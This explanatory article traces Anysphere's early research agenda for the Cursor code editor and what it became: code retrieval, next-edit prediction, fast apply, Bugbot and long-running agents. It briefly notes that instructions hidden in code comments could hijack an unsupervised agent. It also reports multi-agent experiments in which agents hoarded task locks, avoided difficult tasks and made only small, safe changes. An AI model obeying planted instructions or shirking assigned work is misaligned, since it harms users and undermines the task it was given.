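# Cursor's "Problems" posts: Anysphere's research agenda and what came of it

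## What the two posts asked for

Cursor is a code editor that uses language models to write, change and explain code. Anysphere, a small company in San Francisco, announced it in January 2023, and the product is now called Grok Build. Early on, Anysphere published two short lists of technical problems it hoped to solve. By the dates on Cursor's research blog, *Our problems* came out on 12 October 2023 and *More problems* on 25 May 2024. The posts record what the start-up thought an AI code editor still lacked before it had built most of the missing parts.

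The founders were four MIT graduates: Michael Truell, of the class of 2021, and Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, whom MIT News lists in the class of 2022. Sanger told the podcast Latent Space in the summer of 2023 that he and Truell had first trained models for computer-aided design, but had run out of data. Asif and Lunnemark had their own company, called Anysphere. Around December 2022, a start-up programme at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave Sanger and Truell early access to GPT-4, which could debug and restructure code as well as write it. Both pairs decided to build an editor, worked on it separately for a while, and then merged. At the time of the interview, the company had five people.

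They built Cursor as a fork (a modified copy) of Microsoft's open-source editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An extension would have been far less work, but Sanger objected that an extension can do only what the editor's owner allows. By his account, even GitHub Copilot, the autocomplete tool from Microsoft's own subsidiary, could not show several lines of suggested text at once until the VS Code team changed the editor, and a start-up could not count on the same help.

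Anysphere announced a seed round on 11 October 2023, the day before Asif posted the first list, according to Startup Intros. McKay, in *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*, reported that OpenAI's Startup Fund led the $8 million round, which brought the total raised to $11 million since the company's founding, which he dates to 2021. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor together with its tools.) Truell said the money would go towards hiring and research in AI and machine learning, according to *Anysphere raises $8M from OpenAI to build an AI-powered IDE*, Lifeboat Foundation's repost of TechCrunch's report.

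### *Our problems*, October 2023

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The text a tool sends with a request is the context, and the context window is the most the model can take at once. A large codebase was far bigger than any context window available in 2023, so a person or a program had to choose what to include.

Asif began *Our problems* with this problem, though he called the list unordered. In an editor, evidence about what a programmer is doing can come from open files, similar code elsewhere, connected classes, error warnings, and the history of past changes and recent typing. For each request, Anysphere would gather 500,000 tokens (about 375,000 words) from all these sources and cut them to the most relevant 8,000 (about 6,000 words).

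The standard way to find similar code is with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of code, and pieces with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A program computes the vectors in advance and can search millions of them quickly, but the matches are rough because each piece's vector was fixed before the request was made. A reranker is a model that scores candidate pieces by their relevance to a request, so that only the best are kept. It usually processes the request and the candidate together, which makes it more accurate than embedding search but much slower. That is why Asif insisted on a custom, fast reranker, which Anysphere was already training.

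The filter was so harsh at least partly because of price. Sanger told Latent Space that paying for 32,000 tokens of context felt exorbitant. The computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the context length. In large models, attention makes up so little of the arithmetic that total computation grows almost linearly up to about 8,000 tokens, but even linear growth was expensive. Sanger was also not very hopeful about extending the same method to windows of 100,000 or 200,000 tokens.

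Asif next asked for a "copilot for edits". He argued that Copilot saved typing when a programmer wrote new code but didn't help with small changes to existing code. He had in mind low-entropy edits, which a model can predict almost entirely from what the programmer has just done. Entropy comes from information theory, where an event to which a good predictor assigns probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. An event with a 50% chance carries one bit, and a keystroke that the predictor expects with 99% confidence carries about 0.014.

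Asif's example was a rename slightly too complicated for the editor's rename command. Suppose a function used to take a customer's ID number and now takes the whole customer record. The programmer must fix every call to the function by hand, even though the remaining fixes are predictable after the second or third. Asif saw two obstacles. The suggested changes had to appear while the programmer was typing without getting in the way, and prompted general-purpose models were too expensive, too slow and not intelligent enough. Anysphere had been training its own model for some months by then. That work led to Copilot++, a model for predicting the programmer's next edit, which the company later renamed Tab.

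The third item was "constrained, in-flow agents". An agent is a model that works in a loop, searching, editing and running code until a task is done. The harness is the software that runs the loop and gives the model tools and instructions. Asif wanted an equivalent of OpenAI's code interpreter, a chat feature that writes and runs short programs, for engineering in large codebases. The agent would take a few steps and consult the programmer every so often. Anysphere was building a version for folders of a few hundred thousand tokens, and would try entire codebases only if that worked.

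The word "constrained" reflected some disappointment with the company's experiments. Sanger had told Latent Space that the agents produced a lot of code at once, and that it was so hard to check that users would have done better to write it all themselves. He wanted agents to work in small steps with visible results, which also made it practical to ask permission before running commands on the user's machine. He thought an agent working unwatched in the background would need a sealed-off environment, because an attacker could hide instructions in a code comment or documentation and the model might carry them out. He expected a step-by-step mode in Cursor's chat within two weeks. About two months later, Asif was still building the folder-sized agent.

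Asif wrote only briefly about bugs. He proposed that Cursor scan files in the background for possible errors and, during a debugging session, work with the programmer to find the fault. He set no target and said only that there was interesting data to collect.

"Larger edits" meant changes to entire files and directories. To make them fast, Asif wanted a model that could pick out the parts that needed changing and leave the rest alone. Sanger had said that GPT-4 often got line numbers wrong when asked for only the changed lines, and that Cursor worked around this by having GPT-4 draft a change and the cheaper GPT-3.5 repair it. In May 2024 Anysphere took nearly the opposite approach to Asif's with fast apply, which Cursor advertised as making "full-file edits" at 1,000 tokens a second. In fast apply, one model plans a change and a second, faster model writes it into the file.

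Asif's last problem was scale, by which he meant the size of the code index. On 12 October 2023 Cursor held 1.4 billion vectors for 150,000 codebases, or about 9,300 vectors each. He thought this would probably grow tenfold by the end of the year, eleven weeks away, which implied doubling about every 24 days. In AI, scale usually means larger models trained on more data, and the founders were keen on that idea too. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, an interview with all four from October 2024, Truell traces the company's origins partly to OpenAI's 2020 papers on scaling laws, and recalls that Sanger used to wear a T-shirt with the charts and formulas on it.

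Anysphere had written a syncing engine around a Merkle tree to keep the index current. The tree gives each file a short fingerprint and each folder a fingerprint computed from the fingerprints of its contents. If the top fingerprints on the user's machine and the server match, nothing has changed. Otherwise, the program follows only the branches whose fingerprints differ. Asif also expected to need a custom indexing system soon.

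Anysphere deliberately left a large general model of its own off the list. Sanger had once believed that start-ups would train their own models, but by the summer of 2023 he had changed his mind. He told Latent Space that most AI product companies would mainly use other firms' models off the shelf, perhaps with some fine-tuning. Anysphere trained its own models for narrow jobs where the big models were too slow or too expensive. It later went well beyond such jobs with Composer, its family of in-house agent models, first released in October 2025.

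After the six problems Asif added five "future ideas", a sentence or so each:

- **Time warp** would predict the changes a programmer was going to make across several files in the next 15 minutes, and let one key accept them all.
- **Understanding** meant a model that held the concepts of a codebase in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so would not have to look them up each time.
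- **Reader mode** would produce documentation at any level of detail, with a bot to lead the reader through the relevant code.
- **Pseudo-code mode** would let a programmer edit an outline of the code, and the editor would make the matching changes in the source.
- The fifth idea was to end worry about stack traces, the listings of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. The editor would fix the fault unasked.

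Sanger had already described experiments on the second of these. Anysphere trained a model on one codebase to answer a question directly with the name of the relevant function or class, without searching. The method came from a Google paper, and Sanger called the first results promising.

Asif warned readers not to treat any of this as a "be-all-end-all roadmap", because the team used its own product 12 hours a day and kept reordering its priorities. Three commitments among the six problems were specific enough to check: filtering 500,000 tokens down to 8,000, building an agent for folders of a few hundred thousand tokens, and growing the index tenfold, which was the only one with a date.

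### *More problems*, May 2024

The second list, *More Problems*, appeared seven months later. Its entry in Plushcap, a catalogue of company blogs, summarises the post and gives its length as 1,127 words and its author as "Aman", presumably Sanger.

The leading idea was next action prediction, meaning that the editor should guess whatever the programmer will do next, with as little delay as possible. This generalized the copilot for edits, and the post placed Copilot++ and something called Cursor Flow on the path toward it. Lunnemark explained the extension on the Lex Fridman Podcast that autumn. After writing some code, a programmer may need to run a terminal command, which the editor could suggest. If the programmer can't judge a suggestion without seeing how a type is defined, the editor could jump to the definition and then back. Truell said on the same podcast that the next five minutes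 of a programmer's work are sometimes predictable, whereas time warp had aimed at fifteen.

"Perfect edits" concerned the quality of a model's changes. Anysphere had published its work on fast apply eleven days earlier, so the team was presumably now less worried about speed than about correctness. Multi-file edits extended Asif's "larger edits" from files and directories to whole codebases.

Pseudo-code mode reappeared as "hallucinated pseudocode", which seems to be an easier problem. Asif had imagined an outline of existing source code that stayed in sync with it, so that editing either one would change the other. In the later version, as Plushcap describes it, the user writes pseudocode and the model generates real code from it, which works in only one direction.

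The second post covered choosing the best material from large amounts of code and documentation, but it also raised a harder problem, multi-hop context, where finding one piece of code reveals the need for another. Suppose a programmer asks why checkout fails for customers in Norway. The payment function calls a currency helper, which reads a settings file that is missing the Norwegian krone. That file may share no words with the question, so even a very good reranker could discard it if it scores each piece against the question alone. A better model of the same kind would therefore not close this gap in the October 2023 plan. Sanger had described a way around it earlier, when he told Latent Space that people find things in code by clicking through to definitions and reading, and that a model with access to the same tools did dramatically better.

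Bug detection and debugging stayed on the list. According to Plushcap, the post now called for deeper understanding of the codebase and better calibration, to reduce false positives. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the warnings it rates at 80% are correct. This matters especially for a background scanner because most code is fine. Suppose five of 1,000 functions contain bugs, and a checker catches four of them but wrongly flags 3% of the sound functions. It raises about 34 alarms, and about 30 of them are false. Few programmers would leave such a tool switched on. With calibrated scores, the editor could show only the warnings most likely to be real.

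Plushcap's summary leaves out some of the 2023 list, including agents, reader mode and the size of the index. The absence of agents is odd given what Cursor became. The summary also has nothing on larger models or reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a model by rewarding outputs that score well. A summary of a few sentences could easily skip an item, so this is weak evidence that Sanger had dropped agents. The emphasis is clearer, since four of the named problems are about predicting or writing the programmer's next change, with the programmer still at the keyboard to accept it.

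Both posts close by inviting readers to join in. Asif reasoned that anyone who had read that far probably cared about the problems and should consider applying, because people liked the product, the colleagues were very good, and the work was hard and fun. "AI coding is a huge market", he wrote, "And we can win it." The company had about five people and new money to spend on hiring, so it had more reason to publish its most interesting unsolved problems than to dwell on which it would work on first.

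## Finding the right code and predicting the next edit

In 2023 Anysphere planned to select the relevant code before a model started work. By 2026 Cursor's agents selected most of it themselves, and the company had switched off the vector index whose growth Asif had reported.

### From one filter to repeated searches

The original design worked in a single pass. Embedding search and the other sources would supply up to 500,000 tokens, and the reranker would keep the best 8,000. If each piece of code were 200 tokens long, the reranker would keep 40 out of up to 2,500 pieces.

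Anysphere seems to have shipped something similar. Morph, a start-up that sells specialised models for coding tools, wrote in a launch notice on Y Combinator's site that Cursor "roughly" searched by embedding, reranked the results and put them in the prompt. This description comes from a competitor and does not indicate whether Cursor ever reached the 500,000 and 8,000 figures.

The design depends entirely on one guess, made before the model has read any code. In the example of the Norwegian checkout, a model that has read the currency helper knows the name of the settings file and can open it, even if the file scores badly against the question. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, makes the same criticism of embedding search. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* calls it inaccurate for questions that need several jumps through a codebase, and adds that irrelevant matches can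 mislead the agent. But letting the agent look around for itself takes time. Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn finding context.

Cursor's agents came to work this way as well. In May 2026, Cursor's documentation page *Semantic & agentic search* gave the example of tracing data from a shop's checkout to its confirmation email. The agent would first use semantic search, which relies on embeddings, to find a starting point. It would then follow names from file to file with grep, a tool that finds exact text and patterns, and read the files it found. For a broad search, it could start a second agent, with a faster model and its own context window, to run many searches in parallel and return only the relevant findings.

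Anysphere still used embeddings to find code, and trained its own embedding model. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) describes the method. The company used records of what agents had searched for and opened before they found the right code. A language model reviewed each record and ranked the material that would have helped most at each step. Anysphere then trained the embedding model until its similarity scores matched those rankings. For example, if an agent had opened six files before reaching the settings file, the training would raise that file's similarity to the original question, so that the next agent might find it on the first try.

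Anysphere published the results in November 2025. On an internal test, Cursor Context Bench, agents answered questions about codebases, first with only grep and similar tools and then with semantic search as well. Adding semantic search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. The gain was almost 24% for Anysphere's first Composer model, according to notes on a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026). As ZenML points out, the company gave no starting accuracy, which makes the average hard to interpret. If accuracy started at 60%, for example, a relative gain of 12.5% would bring it to 67.5%, while a gain of 12.5 percentage points would bring it to 72.5%.

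The effects on real users were much smaller. Anysphere ran an A/B test, giving semantic search to one group of users and not to another. With semantic search, 0.3% more of the agent's code stayed in the codebase, and 2.6% more in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Without it, follow-up requests from dissatisfied users rose by 2.2%. Anysphere explained the small effects by saying that many requests don't need search, which is reasonable. But ZenML found no sample sizes or significance levels, which are especially important for an effect as small as 0.3%.

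GitHub got a similarly modest result when it gave its own coding agent semantic search in March 2026. Tasks took 2% less time and quality did not change, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026).

Meanwhile, Anysphere was giving agents less information at the start. In *Dynamic context discovery*, a January 2026 post, Katz wrote that as models improved, it worked better to supply fewer details up front and let the agent fetch the rest. The harness did this mainly by saving information to files. When an outside tool returned a very long result, other products might have truncated it, but Cursor saved it to a file so the agent could read the end first and then more if needed. Cursor also saved terminal output to files, along with the earlier conversation once it had been summarised.

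The one technique with a published figure concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server can offer many tools with long descriptions, and the usual practice was to include all of them in every prompt, although most went unused. Cursor moved the descriptions into folders and gave the agent little more than the tools' names. In an A/B test, this cut total tokens by 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool, though the reduction varied a lot with the number of servers installed.

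### Building the index, then dropping it

Semantic search needs an index that stays current as the code changes. Anysphere's Merkle tree reduced the work of updating it. If a programmer edited one file in a project of 50,000, the server could skip every folder whose fingerprint still matched, and might find the edited file after a few dozen comparisons instead of 50,000. Cursor ran this check every five minutes and computed new embeddings only for files that had changed.

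Semantic search became available only once Cursor had indexed 80% of a codebase, so someone opening a large one for the first time had to wait. In January 2026 Anysphere shortened the wait by letting newcomers to a team start with a colleague's index. This was possible because copies of the same codebase within a team are 92% identical on average, according to The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds*.

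Cursor used a simhash to find a suitable one, according to Plushcap's *January 2026 Summaries* (2026). A simhash changes only a little when the files change a little, so the server can look for a close match. An ordinary fingerprint would change completely if a single character changed. Cursor then used the exact fingerprints to limit the newcomer's results to files that their machine could prove it had.

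Anysphere advertised cutting the wait before the first search from hours to seconds on the largest codebases. Kael's Lab's *How Cursor's Code Embedding Pipeline Works* reports that the wait fell from 4.03 hours to 21 seconds at the 99th percentile. The median fell from 7.87 seconds to about half a second, so most users had not waited long even before the change.

Asif's forecast of tenfold growth would have meant 14 billion vectors by the end of 2023. Anysphere doesn't appear to have published a count from that time, so outsiders can't check whether it met the forecast by then. An article on Tencent Cloud from June 2026 gives a figure of 80 million namespaces, or separate sections of the database, with one for each codebase. That is more than 500 times the 150,000 codebases of October 2023, so the number of codebases did grow tenfold at some point. Asif had also expected to need a custom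 indexing system, but Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, found in the company's security documentation that it used turbopuffer, a hosted database, for vectors.

The custom index came later and was for searching plain text. Agents rely heavily on grep, and ripgrep, the version most coding tools use, reads every file. In very large codebases, some searches took more than 15 seconds, according to ZenML's *Fast Regex Search Indexing for AI Agent Tool Performance*, an account of Anysphere's March 2026 post on the subject. An agent may run many searches before it changes a line of code, so these delays add up.

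Anysphere's answer, which it calls Instant Grep, works like the index at the back of a book. It lists short sequences of characters, called n-grams, and the files in which each one occurs. Suppose the agent wants every line containing "import" and, somewhere after it, "PaymentService". Any match must contain the n-grams in both words, so Cursor looks them up, keeps only the files that appear in all the lists, and runs the full search on those. To keep the index small, Cursor stores only some n-grams. It chooses them by how often pairs of characters occur in code, presumably because a rare sequence rules out more files.

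Aigazine reports that searches take about 13 milliseconds with the index on the user's machine, 243 milliseconds if the query has to cross a network, and up to 16.8 seconds with ripgrep. The network delay explains why Anysphere put the index on the user's machine. The ripgrep comparison somewhat overstates Instant Grep's advantage, since 16.8 seconds is ripgrep's worst case and ripgrep has no index to build or store.

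Fast text search then replaced the embeddings. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, records that on 8 July 2026 semantic search disappeared from the list of the agent's capabilities, and the section on embeddings disappeared from the privacy page. The copy that Tech Dev Notes kept from 26 June still recommended semantic search and quoted the 12.5%.

Users noticed that codebase indexing was missing before they had an explanation. In *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, a post on Cursor's forum, Alphayellowcat asked whether the company was giving up one of its main technical advantages. Staff replied that models had become so good with grep that semantic search no longer helped meaningfully, and that Cursor no longer computed embeddings of users' code for search or stored them on its servers. In *Codebase Indexing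 not working in v 3.12 onwards*, Ullatil (2026) had mistaken the missing index for a bug and could not find the change in any release notes.

The best objection in the first thread came from a user who worked with inconsistently named code. Grep needs a word to search for. If someone asks where the software handles shipping updates and the relevant class is called ShippedProcessor, an agent has to guess that name or something near it, and wrong guesses waste time. Staff answered that Instant Grep was fast enough for the agent to try several words at once, list folders and read files to narrow the search. They said testing supported this, but gave no figures.

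They may well be right. The 12.5% figure came from tests with 2025 models, and GitHub more recently found no change in quality from adding semantic search. Dropping it also saved Anysphere the cost of computing and storing vectors for millions of codebases, and reassured customers who disliked having any trace of their code on its servers. But Anysphere didn't publish a measurement of the effect of removing the feature, as it had when it added it eight months earlier. Any loss in quality would show up in large codebases with poorly chosen names.

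Two of the 2023 "future ideas" were about understanding code. Anysphere appears never to have released a model that held a customer's codebase in its weights, despite Sanger's promising early experiments. Its later work focused on agents that look everything up. The embedding model did learn from past work, but only which kinds of code tend to help with which kinds of task. The other idea, reader mode, fared better. A Cursor guide to large codebases shows programmers using Ask mode to have existing code explained before they change it, and having agents draw diagrams for newcomers. The programmer has to ask each time, whereas Asif had imagined documentation that was always there at whatever level of detail the reader wanted.

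### Tab and when to stay silent

The "copilot for edits" changed less between plan and product than anything else on the list. By the time Fireworks AI described its work hosting Cursor's models, Copilot++ was predicting both the next edit and where the programmer would want to make it. Later renamed Tab, it ran every time a user typed a character or moved the cursor, and by September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

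A model that runs that often can easily become a nuisance. Often even a very good model can't predict what the programmer will do next, and then it should show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how GitHub Copilot handled this in 2022. A small separate model computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Anysphere instead used RL to teach Tab itself when to show nothing.

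In a simplified version of the method, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so in the second case it is better to suggest nothing. The break-even point is 25%. Anysphere could move it to any threshold *t* by setting the reward to 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. The model doesn't need to be given the chance of acceptance, because it learns to behave as though it had been. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code.

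Training used a policy gradient, a method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward, the method adjusts the weights in the direction of the average of *R* × ∇log π(*a*|*s*). The average has to be over actions the current model takes, and after even one update, the old data come from a slightly different model. Anysphere therefore released new versions to users throughout the day, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect the data for the next step. The RL was "online" because ordinary users supplied the rewards as they worked.

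The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. The 28% is almost certainly relative, since the post's graph is captioned as showing percentage improvement. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 32% of them, which is again about 25. The number accepted stays about the same for any starting rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users therefore got about as much help as before, with fewer unwanted suggestions (about 54 instead of 75 in this example). If the 28% meant percentage points, users would have accepted about 42 of the 79, and the company would surely have advertised such a large increase.

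Accept rates can also mislead by rewarding short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that optimising the original Copilot for acceptance risked favouring lots of them. Anysphere's allowance for size should reduce this risk, but the company did not publish how much accepted code the new Tab produced.

Other code editors also took up next-edit prediction, including Zed, whose model is called Zeta2. Zed reports in *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* that Zeta2's acceptance rate is 30% better than its predecessor's. Zed trained Zeta2 on nearly 100,000 examples from users who had opted in, up from about 500 for the first version, and published the weights. Zeta2 could not yet jump to other places that an edit had broken, but Zed planned to add this.

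Tab can do that, and it's as close as Anysphere came to time warp. In 2026 Cursor was advertising multi-line changes, jumps between files and "refactors that ripple through your codebase". A programmer who changes a function's parameters can press Tab repeatedly to move through the calls that need fixing. Asif had wanted to show programmers the next 15 minutes of work at once and let them accept it all with one key. Agents do make changes on that scale, but somebody has to tell them what to do first, which time warp was meant to make unnecessary.

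### Fast apply

In fast apply, Anysphere's 2024 method for larger edits, a strong general model such as GPT-4o planned the change in a chat. A second model then rewrote the whole file with the change included. Rewriting 400 lines to change five looks wasteful, and Asif had wanted to avoid it. The obvious alternative is a diff, a compact list of the lines to remove and add.

Bind AI's *How Cursor AI Implemented Instant Apply* gives Anysphere's reasons for rejecting diffs. Models had probably seen far more whole files than diffs in training, and they handled line numbers badly. Writing more tokens also gave a model more computation to get the change right. Of the models Anysphere tried, only Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest, consistently wrote accurate diffs.

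The remaining problem was speed. A language model normally writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. But it can check a guess at the next 50 tokens in about the time it takes to write one. This technique is called speculative decoding, and a smaller model usually makes the guesses. Anysphere realised that in an edit, the best guess is the existing file. In its version, "speculative edits", a simple algorithm proposes the next stretch of the old file, and the server keeps as much as matches what the model would have written. Where the two differ, the model writes the new code itself, and then the guessing resumes.

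The model was the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which Anysphere had trained further for the task. It reached about 1,000 tokens a second, which Fireworks AI says is 13 times the speed of the same model without the trick. At ten tokens a line, a 400-line file would take about four seconds instead of 52.

Anysphere tested accuracy on 450 edits to files of under 400 lines, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. It chose Opus because the model's judgments matched the staff's more closely than those of OpenAI's models did, and it acknowledged some bias towards Claude models. Anysphere's best model beat GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and roughly matched Opus, according to BestHub's *How Fast‑Apply AI Models Revolutionize Code Editing with Speculative Decoding*. Because Opus also graded its own edits, the bias probably put Anysphere's model at a disadvantage against Opus.

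Most of the case for a separate apply model rested on the weaknesses of other models in 2024, and a separate model is less necessary when the main one writes reliable diffs. There was still a market in July 2025, when Morph launched an apply model that ran at 4,500 tokens a second. In the announcement, *Launch HN*, bhaktatejas922 credited Cursor with pioneering the approach and called the alternatives slow or brittle, though Morph was selling a replacement for them. Anysphere doesn't seem to have announced whether it still uses its own apply model.

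Pseudo-code mode never shipped as the editable outline Asif described. The nearest thing is Plan Mode, in which an agent writes a detailed plan before it writes any code, according to Plushcap. This is closer to Sanger's one-way version of 2024. The plan describes a proposed change and does not give the programmer a shorter way to read or edit existing code.

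## Finding bugs and running agents for days

Anysphere asked for better calibration in its 2024 list because false alarms can make even a capable bug finder useless. In the earlier example, about 30 of the checker's 34 alarms were false. Catching the one bug it missed would hardly help, since the programmer would still have to read all the false alarms. If the checker wrongly flagged 0.3% of the bug-free functions instead of 3%, it would raise about seven alarms, four of them real.

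Sanger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024 that even the smartest models, including OpenAI's o1, were "incredibly poorly calibrated" when simply asked to find a bug. He blamed the training data, because the internet has vast amounts of code and plenty of answered questions but few examples of someone finding and fixing a real bug. Asif suspected that models did notice suspicious code but couldn't judge how much it mattered. An experienced engineer remembers the change that took the server down three years ago, and is stricter with a database than with an experiment. Lunnemark said Anysphere could produce the missing data by training a model to put bugs into working code, which may be easier than finding them, and then train another model to find them.

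### Bugbot

Asif had wanted Cursor to scan a programmer's files constantly. Bugbot, which Anysphere brought out of beta in July 2025, reviews pull requests instead. This is easier because the amount of new code is limited, the programmer expects criticism at that point, and the reviewer can take several minutes.

The launch version ran eight checks on each pull request in parallel, each with the changes in a different random order. It grouped similar findings, dropped any that only one check had found, and wrote one description for each group. It then discarded unwanted kinds of comment, such as compiler warnings, used another model to catch false positives, and left out anything it had already posted. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's forum, quotes these steps and asks whether they are as expensive as they look.

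Repeating the checks helps separate real bugs from false alarms. Suppose a false alarm has a 10% chance of appearing in any one check, and a real bug has a 50% chance. If the checks are independent, then over eight checks the false alarm will appear at least twice about 19% of the time, and the real bug about 96% of the time. The checks aren't actually independent, since a model may misread the same line the same way each time. Shuffling the changes presumably made the checks less alike.

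*Building a better Bugbot*, a forum digest of Anysphere's January 2026 post, attributes the biggest improvement to replacing the fixed sequence with an agent. The agent reads the change, calls tools and decides where to look more closely. Anysphere had previously written prompts to restrain the model, but it now encouraged the agent to investigate anything suspicious, because the agent could gather evidence before reporting a bug.

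Anysphere compared versions of Bugbot by their "resolution rate", the share of reported bugs that are fixed in the final code. A language model checks this when a programmer merges the pull request. Over about 40 major experiments, the rate rose from 52% to more than 70%, and the number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled.

By April 2026 the rate was 78%, according to Zhao in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. Greptile was the next best product at 63% by the same method, followed by GitHub Copilot at 47% and OpenAI's Codex at 45%. Anysphere ran this comparison itself, on public code only, and the products had reviewed different numbers of pull requests, so some may have had easier ones.

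Zhao oversimplifies by treating every unresolved report as a false positive. Programmers sometimes leave a real bug for later or make a harmless change to satisfy a reviewer. The resolution rate also ignores bugs that Bugbot misses, so Anysphere could have raised it by having Bugbot report only the most obvious ones. The rise in resolved bugs per pull request suggests that Anysphere didn't.

Bugbot also began to learn what each team cares about, which provides some of the judgment Asif had found missing. It drafts rules from programmers' votes on its comments, their replies, and problems it missed but human reviewers found. It tests each draft rule on new pull requests before using it, and drops rules that keep getting bad reactions. By April 2026, programmers had turned on this feature for more than 110,000 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), and it had produced about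 44,000 rules.

In February 2026 Anysphere released Autofix, which has an agent test a fix for a reported bug on its own remote machine and propose it on the pull request. Programmers merged just over 35% of these fixes, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix*. They declined or ignored the rest, though some may have fixed the bug in their own way. Autofix may have raised the resolution rate without making Bugbot more accurate, because people are more likely to deal with a minor issue if the fix takes one command.

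Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) reported in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that the June 2026 version of Bugbot ran more than three times as fast, cost 22% less and found 10% more bugs per review. They credited a better harness and Composer 2.5, the in-house model that now did the reviewing. Programmers could also run a review before sending their code to a shared repository. By default, Bugbot reread the whole pull request after each update and sometimes flagged code it had already passed, but programmers could limit repeat reviews to new changes.

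BugBot still raised false alarms at times. In *BugBot raising Invalid Bug Reports*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users complained that it kept repeating the same invalid reports, and staff confirmed that a fault had affected some users for a few days.

Continuous scanning was still a plan in January 2026. In June, the documentation copied in Tech Dev Notes' *Bugbot* (2026) described reviews that started when someone updated a pull request or requested a review.

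Anysphere came closer to Asif's other request, for help during a debugging session. Truell had pointed out on the podcast that people also struggle to find a bug by staring at a file, and often have to run the code. In Debug Mode, added in December 2025, the agent lists possible causes, adds logging to the program and asks the programmer to reproduce the fault. It then uses the logs to propose a fix. Agents that run code can also read stack traces and try again, but Anysphere does not seem to have released an editor that fixes crashes without being asked.

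### Longer jobs

The agent described in the 2023 list would take a few steps and then consult the programmer. An agent that works alone for longer needs a place to change code without disrupting anyone else's work, and a way to test its changes.

Anysphere first tried a "shadow workspace", a hidden Cursor window on the programmer's machine. Agents could edit code there without saving it and get feedback from the language server, a program that reports type errors and finds definitions. Lunnemark said on the podcast that Anysphere was using the shadow workspace only for internal experiments. He wanted agents to eventually run code there too, but this was harder on Mac and Windows than on Linux. Sanger expected longer jobs to move to remote machines, and thought reproducing the programmer's setup there would be very tricky.

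Anysphere made progress on longer jobs. Cursor's cloud agents work in virtual machines, and by February 2026 they were producing more than a third of Anysphere's own pull requests, according to Plushcap (2026). Reliable test environments were still a problem.

Long jobs also outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary, but the summary may leave out something the agent needs later. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that Anysphere made summarising part of Composer's training. When the context reaches a set length, the harness prompts Composer to summarise it, and Composer continues from the summary, the plan and the list of remaining tasks. This may happen several times in one job. The reward for the finished work applies to everything Composer wrote along the way, including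 the summaries, so training makes useful summaries more likely.

Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written prompt of several thousand tokens, which listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to keep. Its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000. On hard tasks from Anysphere's internal benchmark, with summaries triggered at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, Composer's method halved the error from compaction compared with the long prompt and used a fifth of the tokens. The error is presumably the loss in score that summarising causes. For example, if an agent solved 60% of the tasks with unlimited context and 50% with the long prompt, it would solve 55% with Composer's method.

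Cursor's best example is a public test problem that several strong models had failed to solve, in which the agent must make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. An early version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, condensing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 along the way. The summary Cursor published lists the files changed, the errors fixed and the main fault still to be fixed, which was that the program stopped before drawing a single frame.

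### The browser

In January 2026 Anysphere published an experiment with hundreds of agents working on one project. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the first design failed. All the agents had equal status and used a shared file to claim tasks, with locks to stop two agents claiming the same one. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents did the work of two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

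Lin then gave the agents different jobs. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task and worked only on that until it was finished. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project was complete.

The main test was for agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Truell said on X that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew more than 6 million views, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune.

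Programmers who downloaded the code found that it didn't build. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) went back through 100 commits (saved sets of changes) and found none that compiled cleanly. The project's automatic tests were also failing, and it had no build instructions.

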